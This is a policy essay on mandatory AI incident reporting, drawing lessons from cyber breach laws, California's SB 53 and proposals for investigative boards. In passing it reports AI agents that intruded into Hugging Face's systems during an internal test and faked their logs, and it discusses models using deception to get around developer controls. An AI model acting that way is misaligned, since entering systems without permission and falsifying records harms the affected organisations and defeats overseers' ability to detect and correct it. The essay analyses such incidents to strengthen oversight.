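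California's legislature nearly required AI developers to report much more. The July version of SB 53 covered any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. It also covered any case, outside a test designed to produce the behaviour, in which a model used deception to get around its developer's controls, whether or not this increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under that wording, because its agents faked their logs. By September the legislature had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. According to the committee's September analysis, this was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

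Thresholds that depend on judgement are also easier to evade. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers, under unclear rules about which defect documents to hand over, denied that faults were defects or were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same faults the regulator had identified. A clearer trigger would be a model entering a system its developer had no permission to use. A developer could apply this test in an afternoon without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

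A wider definition could discourage developers from looking for problems, because they would have to report whatever they found. Arnold and Llerena propose that the law require a minimum level of risk assessment, so that nobody gains by skipping it. Compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI has called for, would serve the same purpose.

The law should also make the threshold easy to change. SB 53 requires a yearly review, but according to the September analysis, that review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, not the definition of an incident. Bommasani and colleagues wanted agencies to regularly revise the reporting criteria based on the reports, but the state instead reconsidered the criteria after a scandal.

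Cyber reporting also shows that reports are of little use without people to analyse them, and AI has the advantage of fewer reports. CISA expected to spend about $1.2 billion to handle some 210,000 reports, or roughly $5,700 each. If a thorough investigation of an AI incident costs $500,000, investigating twenty a year would cost $10 million, so an AI agency could afford to investigate every case. The same treatment for the 26,000 reports that CISA expected each year would cost $13 billion.

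In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend an independent board to investigate AI incidents, modelled partly on those that investigate transport accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board shows that such a body is valuable but that a new administration can easily dismiss its members, so an AI board would need a statute, its own budget and the power to demand documents. The Stanford brief suggests that governments can start small and work with partners, which would avoid large spending or new agencies. That would be quicker, but a partner depends on the developer's goodwill. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

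Funding must also continue after the people who first asked for it have left. California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027, and the health department's security rule lost momentum during a similar change of leadership.

Governments should agree on a format for AI incident reports while there are still few formats to reconcile. By the count Wei and Heim cite, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, and each requirement has officials and software committed to it. AI reporting is new enough to avoid this, but incompatible formats are already appearing. Dixon and Frase compared two volunteer databases of AI incident news. In 2023 one listed 547 incidents and the other more than 1,100 entries, and they classified harm so differently that researchers could not combine them. A follow-up from CSET proposes a standard set of facts for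 every report, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances.

Agreeing too early also has a drawback. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in identical words. Developers don't have to compare three definitions, but all three states will miss any event the definition leaves out. A sensible compromise would fix a short list of basic facts to report, such as the model, the date, how the developer found out about the incident and how many runs it searched, and leave the rest open to revision.

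Congress could set a single national format for AI incident reports. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting could win large majorities in both parties after the November 2026 elections. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and might veto such a bill. By Wiblin's figures, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and create a public register of large developers. The register would at least show how many companies ought to be reporting.

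### Lessons that carry over in part

Deadlines for AI reports are getting shorter, as New York's law and the panel's proposal show. A fast report of a cyberattack can help other organisations block the same attacker. An AI incident can be as urgent if agents are still active in someone's network. A developer that finds an old intrusion in its records has less need to report quickly. A report made within 48 hours may also contain little, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to update it.

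Arnold and Llerena would let developers send a simple notice first and the details later, and would collect less serious incidents in periodic reports. That suits a regulator that wants to study causes, but not an organisation whose systems a model has entered. Services Australia, one such organisation, learned of the intrusion 84 days late. Breach notification laws deal with this by requiring a notice to victims separate from the report to the state. AI laws could do the same for incidents with an identifiable victim.

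Voluntary reporting is harder to transfer. The usual model is aviation, where pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports since 1975 to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use a report to punish anyone. When the railways tried the same scheme, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim think participation may be low in AI too, because developers compete fiercely and hardly any of their staff belong to unions, which help to run some of the aviation schemes.

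Individual employees may be a better source than companies because they often know about an incident first and could report it without their employer's cooperation. In 2025 the legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the panel wants to restore their coverage and extend it to former employees. Anonymity would be hard to protect, though, because there are so few developers that a summary mentioning a failed cyber evaluation in June could identify the company and perhaps the team.

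The lesson about lawsuits is the most contested. Casper and colleagues want developers to document their risks in a form that courts can compare, because they think companies behave better when somebody may later read their records. They acknowledge that lawyers already advise clients not to put dangers in writing, and Schwarcz and his co-authors showed how far this can go after a data breach. Both works therefore support requiring specific facts instead of letting companies choose what to record. They differ on whether plaintiffs should see the records. Privilege would encourage fuller records but make it harder for injured people to prove that a developer was careless. Lawmakers will have to choose, and the choice is harder for AI than for cyber incidents because the developer is more often at fault.

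### Lessons that do not carry over

Letters to the public have little place in AI reporting, because most AI incidents don't give people a way to protect themselves. The best evidence that breach notification laws worked is their effect on identity theft, which depends on people taking steps such as freezing their credit. Someone who learns that a model deceived its developer has no comparable step to take.

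Researchers also can't evaluate AI laws by comparing states, as they did with breach laws, because the same few companies will report under all the state laws. A developer that improves its monitoring for California improves it for Texas too, so Texas can't serve as a comparison. Even a perfect comparison group would not help much with so few incidents.

Nor should AI laws copy cyber laws in making the victim report, since the developer holds the records.

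*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. A developer would have to make a "national security case" before deploying an advanced model. It would also have to notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help change the developer's safety procedures. Cyber reporting has mostly lacked that last step, in which someone with authority must act on the report. But a case made only before deployment could come too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test, and one of them had not been released.
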